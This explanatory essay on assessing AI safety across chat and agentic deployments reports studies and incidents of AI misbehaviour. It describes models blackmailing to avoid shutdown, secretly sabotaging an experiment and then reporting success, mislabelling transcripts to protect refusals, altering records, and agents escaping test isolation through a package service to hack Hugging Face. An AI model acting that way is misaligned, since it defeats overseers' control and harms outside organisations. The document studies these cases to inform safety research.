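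*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared how two models handled money transfer requests in chat and with tools. The rules banned transfers over $1,000 and splitting larger ones to get around the limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules, but with tools it broke or tried to break them in 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Given one request for $2,000, it refused in chat but made two $1,000 transfers when it had tools.

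This is weak evidence about goals. The models are old, there was only one task, and a model that misunderstands a rule may break it without aiming to. The gap also did not always appear. Mistral 7B, the smaller of the two models, obeyed the rule in all ordinary requests with tools, and it broke the rule in 18% of urgent requests in both settings. The comparison does show that a refusal in chat may not predict a refusal when the model can act.

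Safety training on agentic tasks seems to last better. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained four models for safety on multi-step tasks with simulated tools, then trained them to be more helpful on the same kind of task. About 84% of the safety gains survived, though the researchers had expected helpfulness training to undo much more. Developers had already given all four models safety training, yet there were still large gains to make. The result gives some hope that a good disposition can withstand further training, but the experiment didn't test whether a disposition learned in chat would carry over to agentic tasks.

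### What the agentic misalignment studies found

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) placed models from several companies in simulated jobs and gave them reasons to act against the people they worked for. Some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Those results now describe an earlier generation of models, and Lynch and colleagues write in the 2026 follow-up that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. They add that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate of 0% in the original scenario, but the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test.

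The 2026 study placed newer models in new scenarios. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to describe itself, but its managers have overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success.

In a second scenario, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety claim and the model could leak the evidence. Each model went through each of these scenarios 20 times.

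In a fourth experiment, models labelled transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The right label was "non-compliant", but according to the prompt, developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals away. Each model labelled transcripts 90 times.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered company records | Leaked confidential results | Gave the wrong label |
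|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82.2% |

No model was better or worse than the others on every test. Gemini interfered with the experiment almost every time, and 11 of its 19 interventions were secret, yet it labelled the transcripts almost perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the founder's records but usually gave the wrong label. A model's results in one column were a poor guide to its results in the others. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent even within the fraud scenario, where it helped the founder in some runs and warned the investors without telling him in others.

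Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as frequencies. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them against particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they did not find the version that would make that model fail. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not enough to rank the models. The transcripts in the labelling experiment also dealt with matters Claude models tend to care about. GPT-5.5's result of 13 out of 20 does not mean it would alter records in 65% of real accounting jobs.

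Different behaviour can also come from a single goal. Claude's wrong labels and its interference with the experiment might both express a concern for other AI models or for their ability to refuse. The labelling experiment supports an explanation of this kind, because the researchers kept the transcripts the same and varied only the consequences of the labels. When the prompt said that developers would train against transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Mere confusion about the labels would not explain why the error rate depended so strongly on their use.

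This behaviour also carried over to longer tasks. The researchers had models audit another model over many turns and label it at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten. With the consequences reversed, there were no wrong labels in 30 runs, including ten by GPT-5.4. A developer who had noticed the problem in single labelling requests would have been right to expect it in the longer audits. But the two tasks share a subject and end in the same decision, so they are much more alike than answering in a chat window and working with a company's database.

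### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview calls the two possibilities coherent misalignment and context-dependent misalignment. In coherent misalignment, one broadly consistent misaligned agent is at work during most of what the model does, although it may be careful enough to hide. In context-dependent misalignment, the model is more like a collection of agents that different inputs bring out, and at least one of them is misaligned. The model might be perfectly safe on all other inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) had already used the same distinction.

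Real models could fall anywhere between being misaligned on nearly every input and occasionally misbehaving on a single prompt. As a rough measure of where a model falls in this range, Anthropic suggests the fraction of all possible inputs on which we would find misaligned computation if we could read the model's internals perfectly.

The company considers coherent misalignment more dangerous for several reasons. A model that is misaligned on most inputs is more likely to be misaligned when a rare and valuable opportunity comes up. It can take many small harmful actions that add up, or prepare something in one task and exploit it in another. It is also more likely to have been penalised during training and stayed misaligned, which favours misalignment that is hard to detect. Finally, developers cannot rely on coherently misaligned agents to check each other.

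The same breadth makes coherent misalignment easier to find. Suppose testers try 1,000 random inputs and the misaligned behaviour is always visible when it occurs. They are almost certain to see it if 1% of inputs produce it, but have about a 0.1% chance if one input in a million does. A careful agent would hide its misalignment on many of those inputs, but it would have to do so consistently, and Anthropic doubts that its models can yet keep secrets that well. The company therefore relies on its alignment audits mainly to find coherent misalignment. For narrow misalignment, it gives more weight to internal trial use and monitoring.

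Anthropic expects context-dependent misalignment to be less serious at current capability levels, because it sees no reason for such behaviour to be strategic or consistent. For example, it believes that blackmail by Claude models comes from patterns learned in the first stage of training that later stages did not suppress enough. Its main concern is that the inputs that trigger misbehaviour might also be good opportunities to do harm, though it thinks this would be rare. It may be less rare for agents than it sounds, since a password that opens other systems is an opportunity to do harm and is also unusual enough in a prompt that it might trigger misbehaviour. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a later report, the company has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

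The case for a single strict assessment is stronger if misalignment is coherent, meaning that the model pursues the same goal in every deployment. Evidence from any deployment is then relevant to the others, and a goal that would rule out deploying the model as an agent is already present in the chat assistant. If misalignment depends on context, a developer learns most by testing the model on the inputs it will actually receive, which supports matching the assessment to the deployment. Even a very strict assessment of the agent might then reveal little about the chat assistant.

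The misbehaviour researchers have found so far looks more context-dependent than coherent. It spreads unevenly, and chat-style safety training tends to confine it to certain contexts without removing it completely. But this evidence would not include well-hidden coherent misalignment, so it supports the existence of context-dependent misalignment more strongly than the absence of coherent misalignment.

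A developer can reasonably give much more weight to bad behavior in chat than to good behavior when judging whether a model is safe in other deployments. The experiments on emergent misalignment give some reason to worry that a model that misbehaves in chat will also misbehave as an agent, while the remedies that make a model look safe in chat can leave it unsafe elsewhere.

Matching the assessment to the deployment can also miss context-dependent misalignment, because the context that triggers it may be much narrower than the deployment. If a travel assistant were misaligned only when asked about fishing, a tester could spend months on it without ever raising the subject. Neither approach deals well with a trigger that nobody thinks to test, which is part of the appeal of limiting what the model can do when it encounters one.

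## The case for restricting the system instead of knowing its goals

If a model has little access when it meets a trigger that nobody thought to test, it can do little harm. Restricting access also protects against failures that have nothing to do with goals. Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working properly although nothing is wrong with its goals. Their example is a rare string of text that some early GPT models mishandled. When users asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute". If an agent with administrator credentials made an error like that, it could do damage even if its developer knew its goal perfectly. A more limited account would reduce the damage whether the cause was a malfunction or a bad goal.

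### Why act on access first

Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for severe events that are difficult or impossible to contain. The deleted database and the unwanted purchase described earlier are too minor to count. Ideally, they write, policymakers would prevent such events by acting on the capabilities and propensities that cause them, but researchers don't yet agree on what these are. For example, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists persuasion and offensive hacking, while the EU's code of practice lists behaviours such as power-seeking.

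Researchers may agree that a capability is worrying but disagree about what it consists of. Many worry about systems that could spread and sustain themselves without human help, for example, but they dispute whether such a system would have to be able to copy itself. They also don't know how much of any capability is too much. When Stix and colleagues compared company policies on automated AI research, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was whether a system had already made AI progress substantially faster. Capabilities that are each below their thresholds might also be dangerous in combination.

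A developer can take away an agent's permission to delete backups without knowing the agent's goals. But Stix and colleagues offer restriction as a complement to research on capabilities and propensities, which they still consider fundamental. They do not claim that restriction could replace knowledge of either.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Their framework starts with the deployment context, which combines the environment a system works in with what it does there. A military system that only scans and transliterates archival documents shares an environment with one in active use for targeting, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and complexity or a lack of time to respond could let one failure set off others. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, some military uses,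 and AI research and development as high-stakes. They would reject a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

Even with a terrible goal, the archive tool could do little worse than garble old documents as long as it stayed in the archive. If it shared a network with the targeting system, or if officers planned operations from its output, the developer would have to rate it very differently. Stix and colleagues therefore want developers to trace how a failure could spread to connected systems before they settle on a rating.

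The developer then considers each of the system's affordances, asking whether the task needs it and what actions, including harmful ones, it would make possible. The system should also have only the permissions its task requires, which computer security experts call the principle of least privilege. The developer should weigh the benefit of each permission against the human oversight it removes, and should consider whether an advanced system could persuade people to give it more affordances or permissions.

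Stix and colleagues consider an assistant that reads and answers a person's email. The initial plan gives it access to the internet and the user's files and calendar, and lets it send and delete emails and download attachments. They remove internet access because the user can supply any information the replies require. They also remove permission to delete because archiving tidies an inbox just as well and the user can undo it.

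The developer narrows the remaining access because it is too useful to remove. An assistant that can read every file might attach a confidential one to an email, so the developer could limit it to a single folder or have the user approve each email before it goes out. The calendar could show the assistant only when the user is busy. The assistant could see just the current conversation instead of the whole inbox, although this would make it less helpful. The developer can make these decisions without assessing the assistant's goals.

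### Which goals become tolerable

The same approach applies to the agent that moves a company's records to a new database. In the earlier example, the developer would tolerate an expected loss of 10, which ruled out three of the five possible goals. Suppose the developer first cuts the agent off from the internet, then replaces its administrator credentials with an account that can only read the old database and write to the new one. The numbers are again invented.

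| Goal | Full access | No internet | No internet and a limited account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Completion | 40 | 35 | 4 |
| Survival | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Hidden aim | 1,000 | 300 | 60 |

Without internet access, the agent can't copy itself to an outside server, so the survival goal becomes tolerable. The completion goal remains intolerable until the agent also loses its administrator credentials, because most of the harm from that goal comes from overriding access rules inside the company.

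With both restrictions in place, the developer no longer has to distinguish an agent that does what is intended from one that does the same but avoids shutdown. The developer only has to distinguish the hidden aim from the other four goals, and needs less confidence that the hidden aim is absent. If the job is worth 10 and the hidden aim is the only concern, the developer should deploy the agent when the probability of that aim is below 10/70, or about 14%. With full access, the threshold was 10/1,010, or about 1%.

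The risk from the hidden aim stays above the tolerance because the agent has to write to the new database to do its job, and it could corrupt records unnoticed as it copies them. Removing that permission would make the agent almost harmless but also useless.

All this assumes that the restrictions hold. Let q be the probability that an agent with a given goal gets past them, R the expected loss if it doesn't, and F the expected loss if it does. The overall expected loss is

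(1 − q)R + qF.

For the completion goal, R is 4. If getting past the restrictions only restores full access, F is 40, and the goal is tolerable as long as q is below about 17%. If it also lets the agent reach other companies' systems, F might be 400, and q would have to be below about 1.5%.

The value of q depends partly on the goal. An agent with the intended goal would presumably report that it lacks access to a table, while one determined to finish the task might look for another way in. A developer who restricts a system to avoid learning about its goals therefore still needs some idea of how it would respond to the restriction.

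### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company had set up the test environment to isolate the agents from the internet. It had also turned off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents reached the internet anyway on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and found the connection to Hugging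 Face the next day.

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

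A list of these agents' affordances made beforehand would probably have included some software tools and an internal service for installing packages. It would not have included access to the internet or to each other. The agents gained both through the package service, a real case of reachable capabilities extending far beyond contextual ones. OpenAI concluded that withholding direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could exploit shared services with wider access.

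The number of agents probably mattered as well. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a way past a restriction, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. One success gives only that agent access if the agents can't communicate, but it may give all of them access if they can. A developer who tested a single agent against the restriction would probably see the agent fail and might conclude that the restriction was sound.

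#### Restoring a restriction that had failed

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Agents first got onto the internet without permission in May, and around the same time an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had compromised the package service. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

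This is evidence against setting a system's affordances once and then relying on them. The staff knew that the restriction had failed and had just repaired it. Their agents had strong hacking abilities and fewer safeguards than usual, and the tasks called for hacking, so an ordinary company's database agent would be much less likely to escape this way. But an ordinary company would also have fewer security experts watching its agent.

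#### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' goals affected how hard they pushed against the restrictions. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Yet these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board. During training, agents had probed their surroundings especially often when tools or internet access were missing or broken, and some had received rewards for solutions they found that way.

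A restriction can provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. It worked at the task for a long time and tried to break through the package service to reach the files. An agent with a goal like completing its task may be fairly safe under a tight restriction if the task is possible, and much less safe if it isn't. Developers who remove an affordance should check that the agent can still do its job, or at least give it an acceptable way to report that it can't.

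Even afterwards, the investigators disagreed somewhat about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues thought they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each one cared only about its own score. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack went beyond their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

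This disagreement hardly matters for deciding whether to deploy the system, since either motive would rule it out. It matters more to a developer who wants to retrain the model, since removing the answers from the internet would help with only one of the motives.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

An agent doesn't have to break through a barrier that the developer has left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, posted on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each case affected a different organisation, and a company other than Anthropic had supplied the environment.

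bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a "configuration error" had given the models access to the open internet. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and they used only basic techniques. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in a review that it began in response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, so the earliest had apparently gone unnoticed for about three months.

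These cases are weaker evidence of bad goals than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had given the models a fictional scenario and a hacking exercise. A model that believed a real company's systems were part of the exercise could have attacked them while trying to do what Anthropic intended. If so, a correctly configured network would have prevented the attack, even though a perfect assessment of the model's goal would not have.

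They also show how hard it can be for a developer to know what affordances a system has. Anthropic was running evaluations to learn what its models could do, and it was wrong about whether those models could reach the internet. A company that connects an agent to several suppliers' software has to rely on each supplier's settings as well as its own. If it believes an agent has no internet access, it may also leave out other safeguards or check the logs less often, and then a wrong setting does more damage.

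### Users who grant more access

People can also widen a system's access on purpose, without breaking any rule. The owner of the email assistant might turn approvals off because approving every message is tedious, or share the whole inbox so the assistant can answer a question about last year's invoices. Each decision could be sensible by itself. The experienced Claude Code users described earlier were more likely to do without manual approval.

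Stix and colleagues suggest deciding in advance whether an assistant may ask its user for more access. Such requests are useful, but people may agree to them without considering the consequences. An approval-seeking assistant might ask for any access that would make its replies more pleasing, and one with a hidden aim might give a plausible reason for requesting the access it needs. If the assistant has no way to ask, Stix and colleagues think the risk that it will manipulate its user into granting more access is probably low.

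The developer has different remedies for each kind of growth. Stronger and more independent barriers make it harder for an agent to gain access by itself. Regular tests of the configuration catch mistakes like Anthropic's. Neither helps when a user knowingly hands over a password, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't prevent that. A company that hosts the model can at least limit the permissions a customer may grant, assess the model with all of those permissions, and require a new assessment before anyone grants more.

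### Economic pressure and the "state of vulnerability"

Restricting AI systems makes them less useful, and the loss grows as they become more capable. If an agent makes frequent mistakes, a company loses little by having a person approve its actions. If the agent could do a month's work in a day, waiting for approvals might waste most of its value. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic competition to push companies and governments into giving AI systems wider access and using them in more sensitive places, even if they start out cautiously. They therefore think their framework can reduce risk now and in the near future but may not work in the long run.

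They call the likely result a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system already has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them without further human help. Only a trigger is missing, which would be either misalignment or a pure malfunction. People might create this state by granting too much access, or a system might create it by getting around its restrictions.

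They argue from this that society would eventually lose control. Avoiding that would require that no sufficiently powerful system ever become misaligned or malfunction badly while in use. Even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could prove beforehand that a serious malfunction was impossible. A new model, task or permission would also change the risk, so a system that had been safe might not stay safe.

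The argument is persuasive that there are no guarantees, but weaker about what will eventually happen. Stix and colleagues say that most of the pathways they describe lead to a loss of control, but they don't estimate how likely any of them is. Counting pathways has the same weakness as counting shuffled reward functions, because the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

A risk that never goes away also doesn't have to add up to near-certainty. If the chance of a loss of control were 1% every year, the cumulative chance would reach about 63% over a century. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved each year, the total would never exceed about 2%. Which case is more realistic depends on whether safeguards improve faster than capabilities and access grow, and Stix and colleagues give reasons to fear that they won't.

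They don't regard the outcome as settled. They first recommend avoiding the state of vulnerability by keeping the most advanced systems out of the most dangerous roles. If that fails, they recommend keeping any loss of control in permanent "suspension" through layers of protection, including thorough testing, monitoring by people and AI systems, limits on what a system can affect, and emergency plans. They include testing because they expect restrictions alone to become less reliable. A developer might therefore use the time that restrictions provide to learn more about the system's goals, before commercial pressure makes the restrictions too expensive to keep.

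### Whether imperfect restriction still helps

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent escapes as agents become more capable. Readers could conclude that restriction has failed and that developers must determine their systems' goals after all.

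Defenders of restriction can reply that an imperfect barrier can still be worthwhile. Suppose the database agent has the hidden aim and a 10% chance of getting past its restrictions, and that getting past them would bring the expected loss back to 1,000. Its overall expected loss is then 154, compared with 1,000 if it had full access. The developer still shouldn't knowingly deploy such an agent, because 154 is far above the tolerance of 10, but the restrictions prevent about 85% of the expected loss.

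Barriers can also give people time to react. The agents spent several days looking for ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may explain why OpenAI still describes least privilege and isolation as vital while warning against trusting any single control. An agent facing several independent barriers would have to defeat all of them, and each attempt would give monitors another chance to notice.

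The reply works only if developers restrict the system in addition to taking other precautions. OpenAI ran its agents without its usual safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. If confidence in a barrier leads a developer to remove other protections or run a more dangerous model, the barrier could increase the expected loss.

### What a developer still has to know about goals

Restricting a system can replace drawing fine distinctions between its possible goals if the system would need the missing affordance to do serious harm under any of them. The restricted database agent can't copy itself elsewhere or read confidential files, so its developer doesn't have to find out whether it would copy itself to resist shutdown or read those files to finish sooner. The developer still needs to know whether the agent has goals that would lead it to do harm with the access its task requires,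 such as a hidden aim that leads it to corrupt the records it copies.

Restriction also can't replace knowledge of how a system behaves when a restriction gets in its way. A developer can study this behavior without identifying the goal behind it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily models compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. If the result holds up, changing a system's instructions and setup may sometimes do as much good as adding another barrier. But the result doesn't show whether the models would still follow those instructions if they had more to gain from breaking out, which depends on their goals.

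The developer still needs to know what the system can do, even though this approach tries to set capabilities aside. The checklist from Stix and colleagues covers which undesirable behaviours a new affordance would unlock given the system's capabilities, and whether the system could manipulate people into giving it more affordances. An internal package service is a minor affordance if the model can only use it to install software, but a major one if the model can find unknown weaknesses in it.

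A chat assistant has much less to restrict. It has no credentials to remove, and an assistant with the approval goal does harm through its replies. A developer could exclude vulnerable users or block certain subjects, but would still have to find out whether the assistant flatters everyone else.

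## Whether tests can show what high-stakes deployments require

Even a developer who restricts a system needs some evidence about how it will behave. The amount of testing needed depends largely on how rare a failure the developer has to rule out.

### How many clean trials a developer needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and a developer tests it on n tasks drawn independently from the ones it will really face. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean run:

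p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Running time at one minute each | Running time at ten hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours | 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years | 3,400 years |

Developers can avoid a 3,400-year wait by running thousands of copies at once, but they would still have to pay for 30 million hours of work. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the testers notice only half of all failures, they need twice as many trials for the same bound.

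The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks the developer tested. If 3,000 of three million clean trials involved administrator credentials, the bound is one in a million for the whole mix but only one in 1,000 for tasks involving those credentials.

A failure rate is also different from the probability that a model has a bad goal, and the agent's 0.1% threshold referred to that probability. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a bad goal that would show up on one task in 1,000. About 2,300 clean trials would lower that probability to 0.1%. If the goal would show up on only one task in a million, the developer would need about 2.3 million clean trials. If the goal shows up only under a condition that the tests never include, no number of clean trials will lower the probability.

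Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model sometimes got around obstacles in ways its users had not authorised. In less than 0.0002% of completions (single responses from the model), Anthropic's automated monitoring also found dishonesty about such actions or attempts to make them harder to notice. At that upper limit, 10,000 completions would contain 0.02 cases on average, so a test of that size would have a 98% chance of finding none, while 100 million completions would contain an average of 200 cases.

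The true rate could be higher than the ceiling, because the figure counts only what the monitoring caught. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on invented examples of misaligned reasoning, the monitor flagged 72% of them. A METR staff member also found an attack that almost always got past another monitor, although Anthropic doubts that the model would discover such weaknesses by itself.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

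In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each test query by estimating how often it produces a bad behaviour, instead of checking a single reply. If a tester sends the same query 1,000 times and gets two bad replies, the query's "elicitation probability" is about 0.2%. Most of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the researchers found that these highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

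The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the test's ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in a thousand. On this line, the worst query's probability rises to its square root with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 3%, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. A developer might see no bad replies in a test of 1,000 queries and still have good reason to expect some after release.

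The forecasts are rough but useful. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of misuse, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

They also generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its weights elsewhere. Their predictions of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, and developers most need a forecast in those cases.

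Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. More importantly, they assumed that the test queries and the real ones came from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that people may put models to new uses or adapt their attacks. A goal might become active only when the system finds a working password. If no test query contains one, all the elicitation probabilities could be close to zero, and a line fitted to them would not predict what the system does when it finds a password.

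### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

An audit looks more actively for this sort of hidden behaviour. Developers can test an audit by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the auditors notice. Anthropic had run four such exercises by April 2026, and its audits detected the misaligned models in all but the latest.

The successful audits varied in difficulty. In one, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, without accusing two harmless ones, but nobody had trained those three to hide what they were doing. Only one of Anthropic's major exercises involved extensive effort to make the misalignment hard to discover. It used an older and much weaker model, and human investigators found the misalignment.

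Anthropic also tested the automated auditor without human help on models instructed to behave oddly, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. In one of the three cases it missed, the model quietly did research tasks badly, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

If the detection rate really is 70% and the auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean audit would lower a 1% suspicion to about 0.3%. A second clean audit would lower it to about 0.09%, just below the agent's threshold, but only if the two audits' misses were independent.

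In the latest exercise, the audit missed the model because the condition that triggered its misbehaviour was absent from Anthropic's current use. The company thinks the condition could plausibly arise in real use. It argues that a model like this would do no harm until its use changed, for instance through a new tool, and reports that its monitoring detects the misbehaviour when it occurs. This is fairly reassuring if the developer controls every change and audits the model again each time, but much less so if customers can add tools themselves.

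#### A larger trial of automated auditors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) tested automated auditing on 56 models. They trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

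The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and most of that gain disappeared after the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. Developers don't know how a model might have acquired an unwanted goal, so they don't know which of these figures applies.

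Auditing tools also differed in what they missed. With summaries from Petri, another automated auditor, the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it only chatted with the models. With Petri's summaries, however, it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Using several tools should therefore catch more, as long as the agent can interpret their results. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often ignored useful tools or failed to pick out the relevant evidence.

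These numbers probably understate what the best auditors can do, because the agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limited budget. But allowing ten guesses made success easier. Every model also had something to find, so the headline success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Testing dangerous tools without handing them over

Testers cannot responsibly give a model the means to make a chemical weapon, or real credentials for a power company, to see whether it misuses them, so they have to simulate these affordances.

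*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models choose harmful tools in 5,874 scenarios covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). For each task, the model has a safe tool and a harmful one, and the instructions warn it against the harmful one and explain the consequences. The safe tool keeps returning errors while the researchers add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because both tools are easy to use and supposedly do the same job, the choice between them reflects the model's propensity rather than its skill.

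Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the measure of how readily models choose the harmful tool. It is a 2025 model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Renaming the tools gave a more lasting result. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding ones, with the same descriptions and warnings. "Avoid harm" and "avoid tools that sound harmful" lead to the same choice when the names are accurate. Changing the names distinguishes these hypotheses about the model's goal, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

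Simulation can therefore make an assessment more precise. It is much less certain that the measured rate would hold with real tools, partly because the model may detect the simulation.

### When models recognise tests, or think they do

A post on Anthropic's alignment blog warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass every test and still be dangerous.

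To check whether Mythos Preview was behaving well only because it recognised tests, Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent being in a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some evidence that the good results were genuine. But the company accepts that it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

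Mistakenly believing that the world is simulated can also make an AI system behave worse. In July 2026, Anthropic suggested that its models attacked real organisations during misconfigured tests because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers re-ran the model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This makes the incident stronger evidence of a dangerous propensity than it first appeared.

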